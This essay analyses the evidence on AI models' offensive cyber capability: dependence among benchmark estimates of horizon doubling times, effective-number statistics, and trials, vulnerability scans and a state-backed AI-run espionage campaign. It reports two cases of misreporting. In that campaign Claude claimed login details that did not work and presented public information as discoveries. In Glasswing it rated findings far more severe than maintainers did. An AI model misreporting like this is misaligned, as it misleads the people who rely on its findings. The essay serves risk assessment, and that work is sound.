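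He thinks both conditions are easy to meet. The first fails only if a model does worse than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions. The second fails only if the models as a group are much better at agreeing on falsehoods than on truths. Climate scientists would probably have noticed either failure, because they compare their models with observations and with each other. When climate models are wrong, they tend to be wrong in different ways.

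He supports this with an example. Ten models agree, each result has a ratio of only 1.5, and the rival explains the agreement five times as well. The joint ratio is still

$$0.2 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 12$$

which would raise a probability of 50% to 92%. Dethier calls the example arbitrary but, if anything, too pessimistic.

Dethier's example can be far too optimistic for a shared method, because it fixes the rival's advantage at five, whereas with a common fault this advantage grows with every additional report. If each result's ratio is as low as 1.5 because there is a 55% chance of the common fault described earlier, the rival's advantage in explaining the agreement of ten models is about 45, and the joint ratio is 1.3. Dethier is right that the agreement counts in favour of the hypothesis, since 1.3 is more than 1, but his example does not establish that it counts for much.

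His reply is also weaker for hacking than for climate. Climate scientists can compare their models with temperature records, but nobody has an accepted record of how fast hacking ability has grown. If a group of evaluations tended to agree on a falsehood, it could therefore take longer for anyone to notice.

### Months or years, but not four months or six

When agreement fails to support a conclusion, Dethier mainly blames the question that scientists ask. Suppose every model puts climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Scientists can use this agreement to help judge whether the true value is inside that range, but not to choose between that range and 1.0 to 5.0 °C, because any estimate within the narrower range is also within the wider one.

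Scientists can use agreement between results to identify a particular range of values if they know how large the errors may be. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared many different measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He had a good idea of each experiment's possible error, so he could look for the one range of values compatible with all of them. Climate modellers and evaluators of AI hacking capability don't have such limits on their errors.

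The estimates of the doubling time are much better at showing roughly how fast horizons double than at fixing an exact figure. The four in the earlier average range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, and the outliers are eight and 9.8 months, so all of them agree that horizons double in less than a year. The rival hypothesis, that doubling takes a year or more, is incompatible with this one, as Dethier requires.

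If the true doubling time were longer than 4.7 months, explaining this agreement would need a large shared error that inflated the measured horizons by a factor that grew every year. The table gives that factor, calculated with the formula for errors of trend from the previous section.

| True doubling time | Yearly growth in the shared error that would make it look like 4.7 months |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 times |
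| 8 months | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 2.9 times |
| 24 months | 4.2 times |

The overestimated long tasks in the previous section's example would be enough to produce an error that grows 1.5 times a year. Errors that nearly triple each year are harder to find, although AISI's later measurements suggest that the effect of its token cap may have grown about that fast. But the cap makes progress look slower, so correcting for it would strengthen the conclusion that horizons double within months.

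Agreement does much less to separate four months from six. These two hypotheses also exclude each other, but the projects roughly agree only on a range that includes both. Suppose a sound project is 90% likely to report a value between four and six months whether the truth is four or six. Each such report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do ten of them together, with or without a common fault.

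The exact values contain more information than the fact that they fall in a range. Dethier recommends statistical methods that use the whole distribution of results, and inverse-variance and random-effects averages do this. But these averages cannot detect an error that shifts all the estimates together, so an average of 4.9 months with a small standard error is compatible with a true value of six or seven months, unless someone can show that the shared error is small.

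How much shared assumptions matter depends on the decision being made. Suppose the best models can now complete one-hour hacking tasks half the time. In two years, they would manage 64-hour tasks if that length doubled every four months, 16-hour tasks if it doubled every six months, and two-hour tasks if it doubled every two years. A company deciding whether to review its defences every few months or every few years only needs to know that the two-year doubling time is unlikely. A developer deciding when a model will need stronger safeguards has to choose between the four-month and six-month doubling times, and another agreeing estimate from the same method would be of little help with that choice.

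## How many independent results the agreement is worth

Likelihood ratios suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether progress is fast. For a number with a margin of error, such as a doubling time, a simpler way to discount for dependence is to estimate the *effective number of results*, which is the number of fully independent results that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. The four doubling times from AISI, Lyptus Research, Peters and METR had a simple average of 4.9 months. Treating them as independent probably overstates the information they carry by a factor of two or three.

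### Averaging results with correlated errors

Suppose $n$ projects estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two projects have correlation $r$. The errors are unrelated when $r$ is 0 and identical when $r$ is 1.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$:

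$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent results would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two variances equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the correlation $r$ is positive, the equivalent number of independent results cannot exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand projects are worth less than two independent ones.

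The limit exists because each error has two parts. One part, with variance $r\sigma^2$, is common to all the projects, and the other, with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$, belongs to one project alone. Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the first as it was:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits, mainly for errors that follow a joint normal distribution, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ is theirs, as Broomell and Budescu restate it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

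The table applies it to the four doubling times, assuming that each has a standard error of one month.

| Correlation of errors, $r$ | Four results are worth | Standard error of their average | Ten results would be worth | Limit, $1/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 months | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.63 months | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.74 months | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 months | 1.6 | 1.7 |
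| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.92 months | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors are independent, the 95% interval around 4.9 months runs from 3.9 to 5.9 months. If $r$ is 0.6, it runs from 3.3 to 6.5 months, so a doubling time of six months is consistent with the data.

At that correlation, a fifth project of the same kind would raise the effective number from 1.43 to 1.47. A fifth project with an unrelated error and a standard error of two months, twice that of the others, would raise it to 1.68 if given the appropriate weight in the average.

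### Why close agreement does not reveal the correlation

The distances between the results are not enough to estimate $r$, because $r$ describes errors, and an error is the distance from the true value, which nobody knows. The distances between the results depend only on the parts of the errors that differ. The expected variance of the results around their own average is $(1-r)\sigma^2$, and many combinations of $r$ and $\sigma$ give the same value.

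The four doubling times have a standard deviation of 0.63 months. If that is also the typical error of a single project, $r$ is about 0. If the typical error is one month, $r$ is about 0.6, and if it is two months, $r$ is about 0.9. We can't determine the typical error from published standard errors, because they usually leave out errors that come from the method. Even if we knew the typical error was one month, four results are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and any $r$ from 0 to about 0.87 would fit.

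The correlation between estimates is no substitute for the correlation between their errors. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, but some of that probably came from skill rather than shared mistakes.

Measuring $r$ directly requires comparing many results with the truth. Researchers have done this for computer programs and climate models, and in both fields the errors of separate teams were correlated.

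### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers sometimes protect a critical system by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on the output. This is *N-version programming*, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. In two early experiments, researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever two programs produced it, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both programs shared.

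Knight and Leveson published a proper test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and each got a different set so that a common test would not filter out common mistakes.

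Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. They checked the outputs against a 28th program, which had already gone through several million test cases in an earlier experiment. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

At these individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if the failures had been independent, but this happened 1,255 times. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

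Using programs from two universities did not prevent common faults. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

Some of the mistakes were simple. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to test for 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

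The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs, and that voting can still improve reliability, though by less than independence would imply. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

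Evaluation projects choose many of their own tasks, which makes them more independent than the students, who all had the same specification. They are less independent in that Peters, Lyptus and AISI could all read about METR's method, whereas the students could not consult each other.

### Some problems are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how teams can fail together without any contact. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$, which later researchers call the input's difficulty. On any one input, two programmers picked at random fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

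$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared mean is what independence predicts. The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that a tenth of all cases defeat each team half the time and the other cases never cause trouble. Each team then fails on 5% of cases. Independence predicts that two teams will both fail on $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of cases. In fact, they both fail on a quarter of the difficult tenth, which is 2.5%, ten times as many. The correlation between their failures is

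$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0225}{0.0475} \approx 0.47$$

although neither team has copied anything from the other. With five teams, all of them fail on one case in 320, where independence predicts one in 3.2 million.

Human times for long hacking tasks could be hard to estimate, so evaluators may misjudge the same tasks even if they never discuss their estimates with each other.

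Adding teams can also make a vote worse. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong. Eckhardt and Lee show that a vote can therefore be less reliable than a single program, though they think a case that extreme is unlikely. In a milder example with invented failure rates, five programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion if programs failed independently, but 17 are needed.

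### Twenty-four climate models

Climate researchers have calculated effective numbers from real errors. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared 24 leading models with the climate of 1979 to 1999. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, they mapped each model's errors and measured how similar the maps were. Their effective number is 24 if the models' errors are all unrelated and one if they are all identical.

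Pennell and Reichler used two methods to estimate how many independent models a set of 24 climate models was worth. One method gave between three and four. The models shared a large pattern of error, and when Pennell and Reichler removed it from each model's error map, the two methods gave 7.5 and 9. Even then, they estimated that a 25th model would add only 1–1.5% to the information in the set, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

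Shared origins explained little of the similarity in the models' errors. The models with the most similar errors came from the same research centre or shared code, but leaving out six of them raised the effective number by less than 10%. Much of the similarity was between models from separate centres, so an audit that checked only for common staff and code would have missed it.

The figure of three to four is also too high for averaging the models. When every pair has the same correlation $r$, the formula behind that figure becomes $n/(1 + (n-1)r^2)$. With 24 models, an effective number between three and four implies an $r$ of about 0.5. Clemen and Winkler's formula, which applies to averages, has $r$ in place of $r^2$, so 24 models with that correlation are worth only about two independent ones.

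Pennell and Reichler measured errors in simulating the present climate, but errors in projecting future change may be less alike. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, recommend correcting for dependence numerically and then thoroughly testing whether the correction works.

### Correlated noise and shared bias

The formulas for $n_{\text{eff}}$ treat the common error as noise, which could have been positive or negative. Some common errors are instead biases, which would be the same if all the projects started again. AISI's trend and the one it calculated for METR have correlated noise because both use leading models released since late 2024. If the latest of these happen to be unusually good, both trends are too steep, but the next two years of models will provide a fresh sample. A token cap that holds back newer models more than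 older ones is a shared bias because it makes progress look too slow in every period.

If all the projects have a bias of $b$, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose token caps make every project's doubling time one month too long, with $\sigma$ still one month and $r$ still 0.6. The typical error of the average is then 1.30 months with four projects and 1.27 with a thousand. If the noise were independent, the average of a thousand projects would still be about a month too long, but its standard error would be only 0.03 months, so the wrong answer would look almost certain.

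The effective number does not account for bias, and a higher one does not always mean a better estimate. Suppose each of the four projects ran more tasks and halved the variance of its unshared error. The correlation would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 because shared error would make up more of the total. The effective number would fall from 1.43 to 1.23, but the standard error of the average would improve slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81 months. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

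### What to do when the correlation is unknown

**A range from the audit.** An analyst can guess $r$ for each pair of projects from what the two have in common. Such guesses are not entirely arbitrary. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found in *Assessing dependence* that people's direct estimates of a correlation varied less than correlations calculated from their answers to other questions.

Peters founded Lyptus, and the Peters and Lyptus studies share several benchmarks, so their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. AISI calculated METR's figure with many of the same choices as its own, which might justify 0.6 for that pair. The other four pairs share mainly the fitted curve and similar agents, so 0.4 might be reasonable for them. The six guesses average 0.5, and if the standard errors are equal, the formula holds with this average in place of $r$. The four results are then worth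 1.6 independent ones. That number falls to 1.3 if every guess is raised by 0.2, with a standard error of 0.88 months, and rises to 2.1 if every guess is lowered by 0.2, with a standard error of 0.69 months.

This needs a thorough audit, and its result is only as accurate as the guesses. With few projects there are few pairs, so one bad guess can noticeably change the average.

Analysts can leave out each group of projects that shares a suspect part and check whether the conclusion still holds. The two remaining doubling times average 4.45 months without Peters and Lyptus, and 5.35 months without AISI and METR. Both averages are under six months, so the finding that horizons double that quickly does not depend on either pair alone.

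An analyst can check whether the agreement depends on a shared assumption by leaving out the projects that make it, but only if some projects don't. All four projects fit the same curve to human completion times, so an analyst who left out every project that assumes this curve would have none left.

**Grouping results in a meta-analysis.** A meta-analysis, which combines studies statistically, can easily overcount when one project reports several results, as METR does with doubling times for three different periods. A *multilevel* model allows for this by estimating one variance between families of results and another within them, so ten results from one family count for less than ten from separate families. A *cluster-robust* analysis instead calculates the standard error from the differences between families, so researchers don't need to know how the results within a family are correlated.

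Both methods need many families. Treating each pair of projects as a family gives averages of 4.45 and 5.35 months, and an overall average of 4.9 months with a standard error of 0.45. A standard error based on only two families is very unreliable, and Student's t distribution, which allows for this, gives a 95% interval from below zero to 10.6 months. A multilevel model would have to estimate the variance between families from the same two averages.

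Both kinds also assume that the families are independent, so they cannot detect a fault that all the families share. They are more useful within a project that has many groups of similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied the same idea when they resampled whole task families to calculate the uncertainty in METR's trend.

A single project can measure some of the shared error directly by changing one part of its method and keeping the rest the same, as METR did with its toolkit and AISI did with its token budget.

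An experiment on a shared assumption can also reduce the error more than extra projects would. Suppose again that $\sigma$ is one month and $r$ is 0.6, and that differences in how models respond to the token budget cause half of the shared variance. If an experiment let all four projects correct for the budget exactly, the standard error of their average would fall from 0.84 to 0.63 months. Without the correction, it would stay above 0.77 months no matter how many similar projects were added.

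Such experiments cost money and need access to old models, which developers sometimes withdraw, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. When only one or two projects have run them, their corrections may not suit the other projects. For example, if Lyptus's tasks need fewer tokens than AISI's, applying AISI's correction to Lyptus's trend would make progress look faster than it is.

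## Evidence that does not depend on the same assumptions

When analysts cannot measure the effect of a shared assumption, they can look for evidence that does not rely on it. By Schupbach's criterion, such evidence adds support if it rules out an explanation that another similar benchmark would leave open. In most tests so far, a model worked alone, on a target that evaluators had chosen, with no one defending the target. In trials with human participants, the model does not work alone, and searches for new flaws in production software do not rely on flaws chosen in advance. A real attack need not meet any of the three conditions. All of these sources have weaknesses that benchmarks lack.

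### People with and without AI

A high benchmark score is more worrying if an unskilled person could get similar results from the model. In the study that AISI commissioned, RAND tested this with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The challenges formed three complete attack chains and covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

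Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. RAND says its estimates for completing whole chains are generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have had an effect. If RAND had pooled all 157 people and about half had finished, the difference in completion rates between those with and without AI would have had a standard error of about eight percentage points. A true gain of ten points would then have been statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. RAND's comparisons within skill levels used fewer people, so they were even less precise. The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because they make it unlikely that 2025 chatbots could enable most novices to carry out a difficult attack.

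Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this was not significant either, and if AI helped weaker participants to finish, the two groups of finishers were not alike. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. AISI switches safeguards off in its capability tests, so its results leave out this obstacle.

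Five months after the trial ended, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Their instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours.

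The follow-up used newer models and also gave them a different role. In the trial, a person had to ask a chatbot the right questions, judge the answers and act on them, so a novice's lack of skill could hold back a capable model. In the follow-up, the agent did the work itself. Because the models and their role both changed, the comparison can't show which change mattered more. Running the older models as agents would help separate the two effects.

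Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a plausible inference, but researchers ran the agents, not novices. One model also exploited progress that a different model had left on a target, so at least one success was easier than a fresh attempt would have been. A second trial with novices would test the conclusion directly.

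Both studies still have a lot in common with benchmarks because their challenges were CTFs, with prepared targets, known solutions and no defenders. The trial tested whether people can turn a model's ability into results, but neither study tested whether the challenges resemble real attacks. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be close to saturation and call for tests with active defenders.

### Flaws that maintainers confirmed

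Like the tests on nonpublic vulnerabilities, searches for new flaws in production software avoid contamination. They also don't need an evaluator to pick the flaw or estimate how long a human would need to find it. The software's maintainers decide whether a reported flaw is real.

The best-documented case is Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla also published a sample of bugs from its AI-assisted work, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

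These numbers are strong evidence that AI can find real flaws that years of other testing missed. They are much weaker evidence about exploits, because Mozilla generally doesn't build any. It rates a bug as high severity from the way the program crashes, and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. One such bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, which has several layers of protection. Mozilla's logs also contained many attempts at one kind of sandbox escape, which failed because of an earlier redesign.

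The numbers also reflect more than the model's ability. Mozilla built its own scaffold, improved it over several months and ran many searches in parallel, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both better models and better scaffolding for its progress, so the tenfold increase probably overstates the difference between the two models.

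Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they can repair their software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what had happened to the most serious findings by May 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked it | 1,752 |
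| Reviewers found it valid | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a high or critical flaw to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

Six outside firms did most of the checking. The numbers drop sharply towards the end partly because people have to write each report and each patch, and because some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had also only recently reported many of the flaws, and it may have missed some patches. But there was still a backlog on 2 November, when Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities and known patches for 629 of them, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

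Critics have asked how much of this anyone else can verify. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers. It has since released more of its records, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined in September. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counts 2,736 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, including 202 that maintainers had fixed and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

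Garrity therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings its reviewers checked were valid. The ledger can't confirm or refute that claim, because 2,287 findings were still undecided. Only 45% of the findings would be valid if the undecided ones were fixed and withdrawn in the same proportions as the decided ones, compared with about 91% if Anthropic withdrew no more. Withdrawing a finding may take less time than repairing a flaw, which would make the early figures look worse than the final ones.

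His comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A count of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings could therefore be almost twice as high as the maintainers' count.

### Searches that find nothing

The number of flaws a model finds is hard to interpret without the number of searches, and people seldom publish the searches that failed. If one model finds 100 flaws in 1,000 searches and another finds 50 in 100, a list of discoveries makes the first look twice as good, although each search with the second is five times as likely to succeed.

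Anthropic's percentage of valid findings measures how often the model is right when it reports a flaw, but not how many flaws it missed or how much computing each discovery took. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced before anyone checked it, so a search that found nothing suspicious adds nothing to the total.

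Accounts of disappointing searches are rarely published, but Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, described one on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was used to scan about 178,000 lines of code in curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team rejected three as false alarms, classified one as an ordinary bug and accepted one, of low severity. This scan would have appeared as another success in a list of discoveries.

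Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. One scan is weak evidence for this. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone. Somebody else ran the scan, and Stenberg didn't know how much computing it used. Mozilla, by contrast, had searched for months with a scaffold tailored to Firefox, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that the number of new flaws found depends heavily on the software and the effort, so multiplying the Firefox figure by the number of programs in the world would not give a reliable estimate.

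Testers can measure what share of flaws a model finds by using flaws they already know about, but this brings back an assumption that production searches had dropped. The security company XBOW used this method when Anthropic invited it to assess Mythos Preview. It ran vulnerable versions of open-source web applications with previously discovered flaws, and counted a test as a success only if the agent proved within 80 actions that it could exploit the flaw on the running site. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

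A 42% relative reduction in missed flaws could mean a fall from 50% to 29% or from 10% to 6%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that an XBOW chart put the odds of finding a flaw at nearly 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. Those odds equal chances of about 92% and 88%, so Mythos Preview's lead was modest. When Ziegler accounted for running costs, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks, and giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better.

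This result comes from XBOW, a vendor that sells tests of running websites. One of XBOW's main conclusions was that access to the running site matters more than access to the source code. That may well be true, but the conclusion also favors XBOW's business. The benchmark also shares weaknesses with the academic ones, since its security flaws are public and nobody defends the sites.

Anthropic cites XBOW, Mozilla, AISI, ExploitBench and ExploitGym as outside support for its view of Mythos Preview. All five depended on Anthropic for access to the model, and Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mozilla's result adds the most to the other four, because a badly designed task set can't explain hundreds of Firefox fixes.

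### Recorded attacks

Real attackers choose their own targets, and those targets have real defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the developer's account of the GTG-1002 campaign, which Irregular had counted among its signals of rising capability. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of its roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies and government agencies.

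The campaign shows that AI can contribute to attacks outside the simplified conditions of a benchmark. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. They had to check Claude's output because Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, and its estimate of AI's share of the tactical work doesn't measure how often that work succeeded. If "a handful" means five, the known success rate is 17% of 30 targets, but Anthropic may have missed some break-ins, and the attackers picked the targets. Nobody knows how many attempts they made on each target, or how a team without AI would have done against the same organisations. Any count also leaves out campaigns that nobody detected.

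Suppose attackers make 100 attempts with AI, and investigators learn only that at least one succeeded. This refutes the hypothesis that AI-run attacks can never succeed, but it only weakly distinguishes a 1% success rate from a 20% one. The probability of at least one success is 63% if each attempt has a 1% chance and practically 100% if each has a 20% chance, so the likelihood ratio between the two rates is only 1.6.

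The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also shows that AI agents can break into a real company, but it has the same limitation. More reports would not necessarily remove that limitation. Another Anthropic misuse report, published in September 2026, covers dozens of groups, but the number of groups a developer catches depends on how hard it looks as well as on how many there are.

### Does capability measure risk?

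Even a perfect measurement of capability would not show how much harm to expect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment has to identify a danger and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies a danger and provides part of the information needed to estimate how often it will occur. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill and helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are and whether AI lets them do something new.

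Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main historical example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models can write such messages well. An industry group saw phishing fall suddenly that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Difficulty writing the messages was probably not what had been limiting criminals, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

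They then tried their approach on AI assistants by writing 100 technical questions that an attacker might plausibly ask and putting them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. The researchers judged the risk moderate because the assistants mainly sped up familiar work for people who already had some skill.

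That judgement was about chatbots, and the follow-up to RAND's trial suggests it is out of date for agents. Agents that solve formerly difficult challenges for under $20, without expert instructions, change the cost and the skill required, two of the factors Lukošiūtė and Swanda list. Their general argument still holds, and it explains why the price and the instructions matter as well as the success rate.

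Defenders of capability testing can reply that if no model can do something under favourable conditions, attackers cannot yet get it from AI, whatever their motives. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the related objection that broad testing is a useful early warning because nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous. They accept that any risk framework will miss things, but answer that researchers with limited time still need some way to set priorities.

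The reply is right about limits, but they can become outdated quickly. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concluded that the cyber risk from current models had "a clear upper bound" because they consistently failed tasks above a certain difficulty. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's early ranges. A failure is evidence of a limit only for the models tested, and only if the evaluators tried as hard as an attacker would. A success stays informative for longer because it shows something that attackers with the same model could attempt, though not whether they would want to.

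*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to connect scores to attackers' choices. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks and selected seven typical patterns. They then looked for the stages that take human attackers the most time, effort and expertise, since making those stages easier would change attackers' behaviour most. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of their 50 new challenges and none of the 12 hardest. That result is obsolete, but their finding that evaluations neglect the abilities to avoid detection and to keep access to a network still holds. These abilities matter most when someone is monitoring the network.

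### Choosing the next test

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a model can break into a defended network. Three projects have tested the model on networks without active defenders, and all three reported success. The funder can pay for a fourth project of the same kind or for one test with a security team that responds to the attack.

There are three possibilities. The model can beat networks with or without defenders (30% probable beforehand), only networks without defenders (40%), or neither (30%). An undefended test reports success 90% of the time if the model can beat undefended networks and 10% of the time if it can't, and the tests are otherwise independent. After $n$ successes, the probability that the model can beat a defended network is

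$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9^n}{0.7 \times 0.9^n + 0.3 \times 0.1^n}$$

| Undefended tests, all successful | Chance that the model can beat an undefended network | Chance that it can beat a defended one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 40.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 42.8% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 42.9% |

The last column cannot exceed 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, because undefended tests cannot distinguish the first possibility from the second. If the fourth test failed, the probability would still be 42.6%.

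Suppose a model that can beat defended networks would succeed on the defended test 80% of the time, and one that can't would succeed 10% of the time. After the three earlier successes, a success on this test would raise the probability that the model can beat defended networks from 43% to 86%, and a failure would lower it to 14%.

The difference in value between the two tests can be estimated in money. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on stronger defences, and would otherwise lose $4 million if the model can beat defended networks. If the probability that it can is 43%, the expected loss is $1.7 million, so the company should spend the money. No result from a fourth undefended test would change that decision, so that test is worth nothing to the company. If the model failed the defended test, the expected loss would fall to about $0.6 million, and the company would do better to keep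 its money. The probability of failure is 60%, so the defended test is worth about $260,000 to this company.

A defended test is only as good as its defenders. If a model that could not beat a competent team still succeeded half the time against weak defenders, the test would be worth only about $29,000. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. AISI was already working on evaluations with active defences in May 2026, according to The Decoder, but Zero Energy still had nobody responding to alerts that December. Evaluators could learn more from a defended test by also running the model on the same network without the security team, to see how much the defenders changed the results.
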